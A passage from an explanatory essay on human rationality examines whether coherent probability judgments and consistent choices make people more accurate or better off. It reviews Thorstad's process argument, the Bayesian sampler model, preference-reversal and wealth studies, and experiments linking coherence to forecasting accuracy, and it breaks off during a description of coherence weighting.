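The accuracy theorems seem to rule out a trade-off between coherence and accuracy. If moving towards the nearest coherent credences always improves accuracy, it is hard to see how coherence could reduce it.

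Thorstad answers that the theorems compare finished sets of credences, not the processes that produce them. People can choose how to think but can't simply choose their credences, and a way of thinking that produces more coherent credences may produce less accurate ones. Thorstad borrows this distinction from Herbert Simon, the economist who pioneered the study of limited reasoners. Simon separated the rationality of an outcome from that of the procedure that led to it.

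A weather service that uses one crude model for everything might give a 30% chance of rain by noon and a 40% chance of rain at some point in the day. A second service, which uses a specialised model for each question, might give 70% and 60%. The second service's forecasts are incoherent, because rain by noon is also rain that day and so can't be more likely. But if its models are much better, it may still be far more accurate than the first over a year. The theorems imply that 65% for each would be a better pair of forecasts than 70% and 60%, whatever the weather, but not that the second service should switch to the first one's model.

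### The Bayesian sampler

In *The Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) give a more precise version of the trade-off, using a model of how people estimate probabilities. They suggest that people recall or imagine a few cases and count how often the event happens. Someone at a village fair who wonders whether they could knock a coconut off its stick might picture a single successful throw. Taking that frequency at face value would give a probability of 100%, which is far too confident.

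On this model, people correct for the small sample. If the event happens in M of N cases, their estimate is:

(M + β) / (N + 2β)

This is the same as adding β imaginary cases in which the event happens and β in which it doesn't. Bayes's theorem gives the same result for someone whose initial beliefs about the probability follow a particular symmetrical curve. When β is 1, the curve is flat, so every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. The estimate for the coconut is then 2/3.

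The correction pulls every estimate towards 0.5. The estimates for an event and its denial still add up to 1, because the two pulls cancel out, but the estimates for three or more events, exactly one of which must happen, do not. Suppose three such events happen 7, 2 and 1 times in ten cases. With β = 1, the estimates are 8/12, 3/12 and 2/12, which add up to 13/12.

The pull introduces bias but reduces the variation from sample to sample. If the true probability is p, the raw frequency has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/N. The corrected estimate has an expected squared error of:

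[Np(1 − p) + β²(1 − 2p)²] / (N + 2β)²

The first term in the brackets comes from variance and the second from bias. The table shows the results for β = 1.

| True probability | Frequency, 1 case | Corrected, 1 case | Frequency, 10 cases | Corrected, 10 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.028 | 0.0250 | 0.0174 |
| 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.058 | 0.0160 | 0.0136 |
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.095 | 0.0048 | 0.0089 |

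With ten cases, the correction helps when the true probability is between about 0.14 and 0.86 and hurts outside that range. In simulations, Zhu and colleagues found that the correction clearly improved accuracy with one to four cases, as long as the initial beliefs were close to the real spread of probabilities. With ten cases it made little difference.

The model can also explain answers like those to the Linda problem. Zhu and colleagues assume that people draw fewer cases for a conjunction because each is harder to imagine, so the pull towards 0.5 is stronger. If an event has a probability of 0.10 and a person draws ten cases, their average estimate is 2/12, or 0.17. If a conjunction that includes the event has a probability of 0.05 and they draw only four cases, their average estimate is higher, at 1.2/6, or 0.20.

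However, the gain in accuracy doesn't require incoherence. Zhu and colleagues show that someone who starts with beliefs about the combinations of two events, rather than about each question separately, gets coherent estimates from the same sample. In the three-event example, this person would add one imaginary case to each event and estimate 8/13, 3/13 and 2/13, which add up to 1. If every way of dividing the probability among the three events was equally likely at the start, these estimates are also more accurate on average than the incoherent ones.

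The incoherent method saves effort because it doesn't require a list of all the possibilities. Zhu and colleagues add that people probably draw a new sample for each question, so their answers would rarely fit together exactly, whichever formula they used.

It is also uncertain whether people make this correction. On a rival account, people sometimes misremember whether an event happened, which also pulls their estimates towards 0.5 but doesn't make them more accurate. The two accounts make the same average predictions for single events and conjunctions, but not for conditional probabilities. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues excluded participants who had ever answered 0% or 100%. Their model fit best for 60% of the remaining 40 people, and the rival fit best for 37.5%.

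### Could a final check restore coherence?

A person could use the most accurate strategies available and then adjust the results to make them coherent. For probabilities, this works well when there are only a few related claims. The estimates of 8/12, 3/12 and 2/12 add up to 13/12, which is 1/12 too high, so subtracting 1/36 from each gives the nearest coherent set. By the dominance theorem, the new estimates have a better Brier score than the old ones whichever event happens. The second weather service could adjust its forecasts in the same way.

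The theorems therefore apply to processes more than Thorstad's answer implies. If any process ends in incoherent credences, adding an adjustment at the end makes it both more coherent and more accurate. The only drawback is the effort, which can be large when someone has many beliefs and has to notice which ones are related. For probabilities, the trade-off is between accuracy, coherence and effort, and it disappears when the adjustment takes little effort.

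Circular rankings are harder to repair, because a reasoner can't tell from the circle which comparison is wrong. The car buyer who values a star at $1,000, for example, gets two of three choices right. Reversing the choice of C over A would make all three right, but reversing either of the others would leave only one right. Reversing one at random would therefore average 1.67 correct choices, fewer than the original two. To do better, the buyer would have to weigh price against safety, which is the work the shortcut was meant to avoid. Thorstad likewise doubts that there is a "quick fix" that doesn't add substantial effort or error.

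### Three replies for defenders of coherence

If the trade-off is real, it is a problem for the view that people should be as coherent as their limitations allow. Thorstad gives defenders of that view three options.

Defenders of coherence can say that it is a requirement of one kind of rationality, which concerns how attitudes fit together, and not a claim about what people ought to do overall. This keeps the requirement but weakens it, because someone who ignores it for the sake of accuracy may deserve praise.

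Defenders of coherence can insist that people ought to pursue it whatever they must give up for it, but they would then have to explain why anyone should prefer it to more accurate beliefs and better decisions. The philosopher Niko Kolodny had already asked why people should be rational if rationality is only coherence, and the trade-off makes his question harder to answer.

They can also accept that rationality involves weighing coherence against accuracy and the quality of decisions. This is the most plausible of the three options, but it requires explaining how much weight coherence should get. Someone who cares only about accuracy will say that coherence has no weight of its own. It is also unclear whether people deserve criticism for an incoherent belief that came from the best strategy available to them.

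In a footnote, Thorstad considers a fourth option, in which people first choose a broad type of strategy and then apply it as coherently as they can. Thorstad is open to giving coherence a role at that later stage but suspects it shouldn't take complete priority over other goals. Coherence hardly needs priority for a handful of related probabilities, since making them coherent also makes them more accurate. Cases like the cars are harder, because restoring coherence means either doing more work or risking a worse choice.

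## Whether incoherent choices cost people anything

The effort people should put into being coherent depends partly on what they lose by being incoherent. The money-pump argument shows only that they could lose money. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig searched the research literature for evidence that incoherent people had actually lost money or been harmed in some other way as a result.

### What the literature review found

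Arkes and colleagues found 107 articles that discussed money pumps or Dutch books in connection with transitivity. None described anyone being exploited repeatedly because of circular choices. This was a demanding test, since a customer who overpaid once and then walked away would not have counted.

Their largest search was for preference reversals, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on the other. A classic experiment used these two bets:

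- **The P bet** has a 35-in-36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. It is worth $3.86 on average.
- **The $ bet** has an 11-in-36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. It is worth $3.85 on average.

Many people would rather play the P bet but put a higher price on the $ bet. Suppose one of them values the P bet at $3 and the $ bet at $5. A trader could sell them the $ bet for $5, swap it for the P bet they would rather play, and buy the P bet back for $3. The person would then have no bet and $2 less than they started with.

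Arkes and colleagues found that only four of 1,036 articles on preference reversals tested whether people who reversed their preferences lost anything. They also checked 200 publications on the rule that adding an option shouldn't reverse a preference between two others, and found no evidence that people who broke it lost anything. For framing, the closest they came to such evidence was a group of negotiation studies. Negotiators who saw the issues as potential gains usually reached more agreements than those who saw them as potential losses, and in some business classes the number of agreements affected students' grades. But seeing the issues as potential losses sometimes led to higher combined profits.

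In October 2011, a member of Arkes's three-person team asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. The replies pointed to ten studies, and the team thought only one merited further scrutiny. In that study, participants placing hypothetical bets made the same mistake that most people make on the Linda problem. Tversky and Kahneman had found much the same with real payoffs. This looks like a real cost, because betting on "A and B" instead of "A" for the same prize can only reduce the chance of winning.

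Arkes and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence that incoherent choices have costs is not evidence that they have none. Researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to need testing, or they may have looked for costs, found none and been unable to publish.

The design of the tests may be another reason. The P bet and the $ bet are worth almost the same on average, and both programmes in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem save an average of 200 people. People can switch between such options as often as they like and lose almost nothing on average. These tests can reveal incoherence, but they can't show that it leaves people worse off unless someone trades against the participants.

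### Experiments that exploit inconsistency

In the four studies of preference reversals that looked for a cost, experimenters traded against the participants. In Chu and Chu (1990), *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, people whose choices and prices conflicted had to make a cycle of trades that lost them money. They learned quickly. In a group with no limit on the number of trades, reversals fell from 55 to 1 after three transactions. With a maximum of two transactions, they fell from 39 to 5.

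Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2001), in *Rationality spillovers*, studied the same kind of learning over more rounds. Reversals started at 33%, fell by half after three rounds of losses and were below 5% after the ninth. In a 2007 experiment by Cherry and Shogren, only 2 of 54 participants still made reversals after three rounds. The exception was a 1985 experiment by Joyce Berg and two colleagues, in which reversals were already uncommon and did not become rarer, though the average cost of each one fell by 39%.

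Arkes and colleagues take these results as evidence that incoherence does little lasting harm, because people soon learn to avoid it when it costs them money. A defender of coherence can reply that the participants did lose money and stopped losing it by becoming more coherent. Both descriptions of the experiments are correct, so the disagreement is about everyday life, where people may lose money through incoherence without noticing, or may never meet anyone who takes advantage of it.

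In *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) doubt that we can learn much about ordinary markets from the experiments. In the laboratory, people lose money within minutes of the choice that caused the loss, and they can see why. Outside the laboratory, such obvious exploitation is mostly limited to confidence tricks, and people probably protect themselves with simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door, rather than by making their preferences consistent.

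Loomes and colleagues ran an experiment in which participants traded repeatedly but nobody exploited their inconsistencies. The gap between the prices at which people would buy and sell the same thing shrank with experience, but preference reversals did not become less common. An earlier experiment had found fewer reversals after five auctions. Loomes and colleagues suggest that its participants may have moved their prices towards the market prices they had seen, which would mostly lower their prices for the $ bet.

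If preference reversals seldom lose people money in ordinary markets, people have less reason to correct them. A person might then make the same small mistake for years. This possibility weakens the argument that people would learn to avoid any costly incoherence.

People may not need to lose real money to learn either. In one version of Cherry and Shogren's experiment, teaching participants about money pumps through hypothetical examples also reduced preference reversals. In *The Role of Pre-play Learning in Understanding and Eliminating the Preference Reversal* (2015), Kim and Hoffman removed reversals by letting people watch the lotteries being played before making any decisions.

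The lessons carried over to other tasks. Chu and Chu found fewer reversals in new pairs of bets, and Cherry and colleagues found fewer in hypothetical choices about experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. People mainly became more consistent by lowering their price for the $ bet. This stops the losses, but it doesn't show that the lower price better reflects what the bet is worth to them. Someone who enjoys long shots could have become just as consistent by choosing the $ bet over the P bet.

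### Do inconsistent people earn more?

Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2010), in *Inconsistency Pays?*, found that people who made inconsistent choices earned more than those who didn't. They asked 881 people in Canada to make 40 choices between a smaller payment and a larger, later one, and 32 choices involving risk. They counted a person as time-inconsistent if the return that person required for waiting a month or a year changed with the date the wait began, and 758 people met this definition. On the risky choices, 553 people violated expected utility theory, for example by taking a gamble in one question and avoiding a gamble with the same average payoff in another.

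Berg and colleagues found that time-inconsistent people earned an average of $213 more than consistent ones, and people who violated expected utility theory earned $112 more than those who didn't. The highest and lowest earners were $1,159 apart. The researchers calculated these earnings, which people did not take home, by adding up the value of all 72 choices, counting gambles at their average payoff and discounting later payments by 5% a year.

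This measure rewards patience. The table shows how it would score three people who answer two of the questions about waiting.

| | $65 now or $78 in a year | $65 in a year or $78 in two years | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently impatient | $65 | $65 | $126.90 |
| Inconsistent | $65 | $78 | $135.75 |
| Consistently patient | $78 | $78 | $145.03 |

The inconsistent person does better than the consistently impatient one but worse than the consistently patient one. Every later payment in the study offered a return of at least 5% a year, so someone who always waited would have been consistent and received the highest possible total.

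Berg and colleagues asked participants about waiting a month, starting either today or a year from now. The answers of 302 people were consistent across the two cases, but 207 of them would not wait even for a return of 50% a year. The inconsistent participants earned more largely because they were willing to wait at least some of the time. The study is good evidence that coherence doesn't guarantee high earnings, but it gives little reason to think that people would earn more by becoming less coherent.

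The measure also favours risk-taking, because it scores a gamble by its average payoff without adjusting for risk. People who violated expected utility theory took more risk than others, and allowing for this reduced their advantage from $112 to $56. However, risk explains almost none of time-inconsistent people's advantage. Even among those who violated expected utility theory, $93 of the $112 came from the questions about waiting. Berg and colleagues also controlled for age, household income, success in school and other characteristics, but not for overall patience.

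Berg and colleagues say that the result does not prove that time-inconsistent people are generally better off. They also cite a study suggesting that some people guard against their own inconsistency. Bank customers who made time-inconsistent choices were especially likely to pick savings accounts that restricted how they could use their money, even though these accounts paid no more interest. Such precautions can prevent large losses, but they can cause problems if the saver needs the money unexpectedly.

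### Consistency and household wealth

The best evidence that incoherence is costly comes from *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014), which links the consistency of people's choices to their household wealth. 1,182 Dutch adults each answered 25 questions about how to divide points between two accounts. A computer would pick one account at random, with equal chances, and pay out the points in it. Points were cheaper in one account than the other, and prices changed from question to question.

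To see how choices can conflict, suppose that in one question someone can put 100 points in account X, 50 in account Y, or any mix that gives up two points in X for each point in Y. In another question, the limits are 50 points in X and 100 in Y.

| | Maximum in X | Maximum in Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 100 | 50 | 20 in X, 40 in Y |
| Second question | 50 | 100 | 40 in X, 20 in Y |

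In the first question, the person chose 20 points in X and 40 in Y when 40 in X and 20 in Y would have taken only 80% of their budget, so they seem to prefer the first combination. Their choice in the second question implies the opposite preference. Choi and colleagues scored people by how far their budgets would have to shrink to remove all such conflicts. This person scores 0.8, a perfectly consistent person scores 1, and the average in the experiment was 0.881.

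These choices are also wasteful. In the first question, the person could have had 40 points in X and 30 in Y, which would have paid 40 or 30 with equal chances, instead of 20 or 40. But consistent choices can be wasteful too. Someone who put every point in account X would score 1, even though X was often more expensive. In the experiment, 29 people put almost everything in the same account nearly every time.

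The analysis of wealth covered 517 households and used the score of the person most involved in managing each household's finances. In the main analysis in the 2013 working paper, Choi and colleagues found that a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 18% more wealth, after adjusting for income, education, occupation, age and family circumstances. Other versions of the analysis gave figures from 15% to 19%. Adding controls for past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or expected lifespan changed the result little. If there were no real association, a result at least this large would occur by chance about 1.7% of the time.

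Housing is one possible explanation. People who scored one standard deviation higher for consistency were 4.7 percentage points more likely to own a home, and Dutch tax rules favoured homeowners. Consistent people may have been better at spotting this advantage. If so, consistency would be a sign of good financial judgment, but that wouldn't show that incoherent choices themselves made anyone poorer.

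Choi and colleagues interpret the score as a measure of a general ability to make good decisions. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving a similar experiment to 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. They found no correlation between customers' consistency in the experiment and their consistency in two years of meat and vegetable purchases. The experimental scores for risky, social and food choices were moderately correlated.

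This result makes it less likely that a single ability governs all economic choices. But the supermarket scores may be imprecise, because Chen and colleagues had to combine many products into one average price for meat and one for vegetables, and because a shopper whose tastes change with the season can look inconsistent. The result also doesn't contradict the link with wealth, since wealth may depend more on decisions about mortgages and investments than on food shopping.

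Economists can also measure inconsistent shopping in money. The money pump index that Chen and colleagues used estimates what share of a shopper's spending a trader could extract by exploiting pairs of conflicting purchases. In the example with the two accounts, it would be 20%. But a high score doesn't mean that the shopper has lost anything, because supermarkets don't normally trade with their customers this way.

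### Decision-making competence and life outcomes

Some psychologists combine several tests of judgment into one score for decision-making competence. In *Decision-making competence*, Parker and Fischhoff (2005) gave people seven tasks to see whether some did consistently better and whether this was related to their behaviour in real life. People who did badly were more likely to take certain harmful risks. This was one of the ten studies suggested to Arkes and colleagues, who set it aside because it did not link incoherence in one area of life to worse results in the same area. But if incoherence reflects a general weakness in decision making, it could do harm in other areas.

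Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff developed a version of the test for adults in 2007 and compared people's scores with their answers to a questionnaire about bad outcomes. *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence* explains that the questionnaire covers events that could result from poor decisions, including bankruptcy. The UBC Sauder business school's summary of research on the test, *Adult Decision Making Competence*, gives a correlation of 0.29 between competence and better outcomes, which means the two measures share about 8% of their variation. The outcomes were self-reported, so people who remember or admit fewer mistakes would appear to have made better decisions.

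The total score measures coherence along with other things. Some tasks test whether people's answers change with the wording of a question or whether their probability judgments fit together. Others test whether their confidence matches their accuracy, or whether they can abandon a failing project after spending money on it. A correlation with the total therefore doesn't show how much coherence contributes to that correlation.

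### Intelligence and other explanations

Intelligence may explain both why some people give more consistent answers in experiments and why they earn more, save more and avoid more trouble. If so, making someone's choices more consistent might not improve their life. But Bruine de Bruin and her colleagues found in 2007 that decision-making competence still predicted outcomes after they controlled for cognitive ability. *Decision-Making Competence* (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff, 2020) reviews evidence that tests of this competence measure more than fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

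Choi and colleagues checked for the influence of intelligence with the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. Scores on the test had a correlation of only 0.19 with consistency. Each additional correct answer was associated with about 12% more wealth, and including the test made the link between consistency and wealth somewhat weaker. But three questions can't measure intelligence precisely, and only 467 of the participants had taken the test, so Choi and colleagues gave everyone else the average score. Their analysis could therefore have missed much of the effect of intelligence.

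Wealth may also affect consistency. People with savings and investments have more practice at dividing money between assets, which was the task in the experiment. Chen and colleagues found that their participants' consistency was related to learning during the experiment, the use of simple rules and cognitive ability. All of these could differ between richer and poorer people for reasons unrelated to how good their earlier decisions were.

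The evidence makes it fairly likely that people who choose inconsistently tend to do worse in some areas of life, but it doesn't show how much of the difference their inconsistency causes. The arbitrage experiments do show that inconsistency causes losses, but only when someone deliberately exploits it.

### An experiment that could measure the cost

Researchers could settle more of this question by randomly assigning people to training that makes their choices more consistent. The training would have to help people notice conflicts between their own choices without teaching them to be more patient, take more risks or buy particular products. Otherwise, it might raise their wealth for reasons unrelated to coherence. A control group could spend as long on general financial information. Cherry and Shogren's hypothetical examples suggest that short training can work, at least for preference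 reversals.

Wealth alone would be a poor measure of success, because it varies so much between households. If the whole association in Choi and colleagues' study were causal, and training raised consistency by a quarter of a standard deviation, wealth would rise by about 4.5%. Given the spread in their data, a study would need roughly 20,000 households in each group to have a good chance of detecting this rise, or fewer if it also measured everyone's wealth beforehand.

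A smaller study could look for losses that are easier to trace, such as avoidable bank charges or paying more for a product than the same shop charges for an identical one. It should also ask people about their goals at the start, since someone who spends more on travel and retires with less money has not necessarily made a mistake. If the training made people more consistent but had no effect on avoidable losses or progress towards their goals over several years, that would be much better evidence that ordinary incoherence is harmless than the lack of studies Arkes and colleagues found.

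## Whether more coherent people judge more accurately

Incoherence could also harm people by making their beliefs less accurate. The accuracy theorems don't settle whether it does, because they compare an incoherent person only with a coherent version of themselves. To find out, researchers have to test the same people on both standards. Early attempts found little or no link between coherence and accuracy.

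### Early tests

In a 1994 study, psychologist George Wright and three colleagues asked 35 university students to forecast the last three rounds of the 1989 World Snooker Championship. The students also judged combinations of results, which showed how well their probabilities fitted together. According to Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, the less coherent students were no worse calibrated than the others. A 1988 study by Wright's group also found no significant correlation between coherence and calibration.

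A forecaster can be incoherent and still perfectly calibrated. The tennis forecaster described earlier was incoherent about every match, but her errors cancelled out. Wright and colleagues therefore go too far when they infer that an incoherent forecaster can't be systematically well calibrated. They base this on a comparison with an elastic ruler, which can't be trusted because its length keeps changing.

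In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) give two reasons to doubt the early results. First, the studies were too small. A study of 35 people has only about a 40% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. Second, the early researchers scored accuracy and coherence differently. Overestimates and underestimates both counted against a student's accuracy but cancelled out in the measure of coherence, so a student whose probabilities added up to 120% in one case and 80% in another could look coherent.

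Mellers and colleagues list several other studies that found weak links between coherence and accuracy, including Adam and Reyna's 2005 study of experts on sexually transmitted infections, described earlier. Group averages alone don't rule out a link, because a group can do well on one standard and badly on the other even if its more coherent members are also its more accurate ones. In a 2006 study of doctors, those with more expertise gave more accurate estimates but broke a basic rule of probability just as often as those with less.

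Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, looked for a link between coherence and accuracy among people who ought to be good at probability. They surveyed 133 men, 123 of them economists, about prostate cancer screening at the annual meeting of the American Economic Association. An interviewer first asked for the chances that a randomly chosen American man will ever be diagnosed with prostate cancer and that he will die of it. The published figures were 17.7% and 2.8%. Berg and colleagues measured accuracy by how far, proportionally, the answers were from these figures.

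The interviewer then explained that, among men in their 50s without symptoms, 5% test positive and 2.5% have the disease. Each respondent estimated the probability that a man with a positive test has cancer, and the probability that a man with cancer tests positive. Multiplying the first answer by 5% and the second by 2.5% should give the same result, the share of all men who have cancer and also test positive, so the first answer should be exactly half the second. The published figures, 34% and 68%, fit this ratio. Answers of 10% and 20% also fit it, so a respondent could be coherent without knowing anything about the disease.

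Only 24 respondents were exactly coherent. Their estimates of the two lifetime risks were typically wrong by a factor of about 3.5, compared with 2.5 for everyone else, and they included the two least accurate people in the survey. That difference could be due to chance. Berg and colleagues divided the sample in four ways, and in two of them the more coherent group was significantly less accurate, but these comparisons overlap and depend on the cutoff for coherence.

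Across the 125 people in the main analysis, the correlation between incoherence and inaccuracy was −0.042, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.22 to 0.13. The survey is therefore good evidence against a strong link among economists, but it does not rule out a weak one.

### Coherence and accuracy on different questions

Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, ran a more sensitive test with poker players. They recruited 45 people who had never played and 37 occasional players from a paid research panel, and 186 experts from an online forum for professionals. In Texas hold'em poker, the dealer turns over three cards, called the flop, that all the players share. Participants had a minute per question to estimate how many flops in 1,000 would fit a given description.

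The questions came in sets of three, and every flop fits exactly one description in each set. For example, the three cards can come from one suit, two suits or three. In 1,000 flops, these outcomes occur about 52, 551 and 398 times. If someone answers 100, 500 and 450, the answers add up to 1,050 instead of 1,000, which gives an incoherence score of 0.05. The errors are 48, 51 and 52, and their total, 151, measures inaccuracy.

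Zhu and colleagues did not compare a person's incoherence and inaccuracy on the same set of questions, because the two scores can be correlated even when people answer at random. Correct answers always add up to 1,000, and a single careless slip can worsen both scores. When Zhu and colleagues simulated random answers to the snooker questions, two of the three measures of incoherence correlated with the number of wrong predictions, at 0.19 and 0.24.

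Zhu and colleagues report that in the snooker data, more coherent students picked more winners, with correlations of 0.22, 0.39 and 0.39 on the three measures. Random answering could account for much of the first correlation and some of one of the other two. The remaining measure showed no such effect in the simulation, so its correlation of 0.39 is real evidence of a link. Wright's group had found no link because they measured calibration, and a student can be well calibrated without being good at picking winners.

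The poker experiment had three sets of questions about cards and three matching sets about balls in an urn. Pairing the coherence of each set with the accuracy of each of the other five gives 30 correlations for each group of participants.

| | Participants | Significantly positive correlations, out of 30 | Significantly negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 45 | 25 | 0 |
| Occasional players | 37 | 16 | 0 |
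| Experts | 186 | 27 | 0 |

If coherence and accuracy were unrelated, one would expect about one significantly positive result in each group. The 30 correlations aren't independent, because the same people produced all of them, but the average correlation was also significantly above zero in every group. Experts were both more coherent and more accurate than the others.

The link between incoherence and inaccuracy was weaker when Zhu and colleagues instead measured incoherence by counting mistakes like the one most people make about Linda. For example, it is a mistake to judge three cards of the same rank more common than three cards of different suits, because three cards of the same rank always come from different suits. The average correlation with inaccuracy was 0.14 for novices, 0.18 for occasional players and 0.24 for experts, and only the experts' figure was clearly different from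 zero.

Poker experience doesn't seem to explain the link. The link appeared among people who had never played, and it hardly changed when Zhu and colleagues controlled for how often people had played in the past year. Participants also did as well with the unfamiliar urn as with the cards, though most noticed that the two tasks were very similar.

The experiment is a limited guide to everyday judgment. Anyone with enough skill and time could calculate the right answers from the make-up of the pack, so a good grasp of probability helps with both scores. It helps much less with questions such as whether a government will fall. The experts were also unpaid, and only 306 of the 906 people who responded on the forum finished the survey, so those who did were probably unusually keen.

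### Why the economists' survey might have missed a link

Zhu and colleagues then asked what the economists' survey should have found if there were a link between coherence and accuracy. They used the Bayesian sampler, described earlier, in which people estimate a probability by imagining a few cases and pulling the result towards 50%. In this model, people who imagine more cases should be both more coherent and more accurate. Zhu and colleagues simulated a survey in which 90% of economists imagined ten cases for each question and 10% imagined only one.

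Even so, the expected correlation was only 0.086, and a survey of this size had a 21% chance of finding a significant result. A survey would need about 1,000 respondents to have a good chance of detecting such a weak correlation. Zhu and colleagues compare the 0.086 with an observed value of −0.06, but that is the slope of Berg and colleagues' regression line, not the correlation. The slope and the correlation differ too little to affect the conclusion.

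The expected correlation depends on the model's assumptions. It would probably be higher if economists varied more in how many cases they imagined, and the survey's result would then be stronger evidence against a link between coherence and accuracy. The model also assumes that people draw their cases from the true probabilities. But the respondents' average estimate of the lifetime risk of dying from prostate cancer was 6%, about twice the published figure. Differences in medical knowledge would make any link harder to see. The simulation is therefore a good reason not to treat the survey as proof that coherence and accuracy are unrelated, but it doesn't show that they were related among these economists.

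### Superforecasters and the Coherence Forecasting Scale

Researchers have also tested the coherence of people already known to be accurate. In four forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, thousands of people forecast world events, such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by a certain date. The organisers called the most accurate 2% each year "superforecasters". Mellers and colleagues gave a series of probability problems to superforecasters, less accurate forecasters from the same tournaments, and undergraduates.

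In one problem, 1% of women who attend routine breast screening at age 40 have cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. By Bayes's theorem, a woman with a positive result has a 7.8% chance of having cancer. Other problems asked people to choose the more informative of two medical tests, or to decide whether to order a test that couldn't change the treatment.

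| Correct answers | Superforecasters | Other forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer problem | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Similar problem about HIV, stated in whole numbers | 78% | 49% | 44% |
| Chose the more informative test | 77% | 63% | 54% |
| Declined the pointless test | 71% | 63% | 38% |

The superforecasters did better than the other forecasters on all five problems that required Bayes's theorem. More of them knew the theorem, but the superforecasters who got a problem wrong had no better intuition for the answer, since they were usually about as far off as other people who got it wrong.

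These problems mostly test whether someone can apply the rules of probability to numbers the researcher provides. They don't show whether the superforecasters' own forecasts were consistent with one another. The groups also differed in other ways. Superforecasters had worked in elite teams, were more motivated and scored higher on intelligence tests than the average forecaster, while the comparison group had worked alone with no training in probability.

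Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, provide more direct evidence. They developed the Coherence Forecasting Scale, a questionnaire that tests how well people understand and apply several rules of probability. One of them is monotonicity, which implies, for example, that a share price can't be more likely to pass $60 than to pass $50. In three forecasting tournaments with rewards for accuracy, people who scored higher on the questionnaire made more accurate forecasts. Their scores explained differences in accuracy better than any other personal characteristic the researchers measured.

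This extends the link from card games to forecasts of real events. It is also useful in practice, because an organisation can give people the questionnaire before the outcomes of any of their forecasts are known. Even if the scale is the best available predictor, it may leave most of the differences between forecasters unexplained. Like the medical test problems, it measures skill with probability, which people may not apply to every forecast they make.

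### Correcting incoherent probabilities

If incoherence makes forecasts less accurate, someone else can try to remove it afterwards. One way is coherentization, the adjustment described earlier, which replaces a set of probabilities with the nearest coherent set. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.7 that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, 0.2 that Buzz Aldrin was, and 0.6 that it was one or the other. The first two should add up to the third, but their total is 0.3 too high. Coherentization spreads the correction equally, subtracting 0.1 from each of the first two and adding 0.1 to the third.

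| | Armstrong | Aldrin | One or the other | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.29 |
| Coherentized answers | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.26 |
| Truth | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The total improves by 0.03 even though the answer about Armstrong gets worse, and it would have improved by the same amount whoever had been first on the moon. The method works without any knowledge of the moon landing, so it can't much help someone who is badly informed.

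The gain can be much larger when people are very incoherent. In a 2018 experiment, 50 British intelligence analysts estimated the probability that a captured man belonged to each of four fictional tribes. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, Bayes's theorem gives probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%. The analysts' four probabilities added up to about 165% on average.

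The researchers first coherentized each analyst's answers and then averaged the answers of all 50.

| | Average error, in percentage points | Reduction from the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 23 | |
| After coherentizing | 15 | 35% |
| After also averaging all 50 analysts | 9 | 40% |

Together, the two steps reduced the error by 61%. Coherentizing accounted for a little more than half of the improvement, and averaging for the rest. Combining the judgments of just three analysts was enough to get most of the benefit of averaging.

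Coherentizing random numbers reduced their error from 33 points to 21, about the same proportion as for the analysts, so the analysts' improvement doesn't mean that they had useful knowledge hidden under their incoherence. Someone who knew nothing and gave each tribe a probability of 25% would have had an average error of 13.5 points, which is better than the typical analyst even after coherentizing. Someone who ignored the 12 characteristics and repeated the tribes' shares of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) would have had an error of 9.5 points, almost as good as the combined answer of all 50 analysts.

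Coherentizing helped because the analysts' totals were far too high. Subtracting the same amount from each probability fixes the total but doesn't change which tribe looks most likely. Averaging the analysts' answers improved their ranking of the tribes, while averaging random numbers did not. The analysts therefore knew something about which tribes were more likely, and combining their answers made better use of that knowledge.

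Some other ways of making forecasts coherent may not improve accuracy. A forecaster can estimate the probability of one event, then of a second event if the first happens, and multiply the two to get the probability of both. Wright and colleagues report that forecasts calculated this way in the 1988 study were no better calibrated than forecasts people made directly. If the right figures are 0.7 and 0.7, for example, the probability of both events is 0.49. Someone who overestimates each figure by 0.1 gets 0.64, which is 0.15 too high. The calculated forecasts are coherent, but they aren't the coherent set nearest to the person's original forecasts, so the guarantee of greater accuracy doesn't apply.

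### Giving coherent judges more weight

When several people answer the same questions, an organisation can also use their coherence to decide whom to trust. Coherence weighting gives the more coherent people more influence over the group's answer. A common measure of incoherence is the distance between someone's original probabilities and the nearest coherent ones. In the moon example, it is the square root of 0.03, or about 0.17. One formula turns this distance, d, into a weight:

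weight = e^(−βd)

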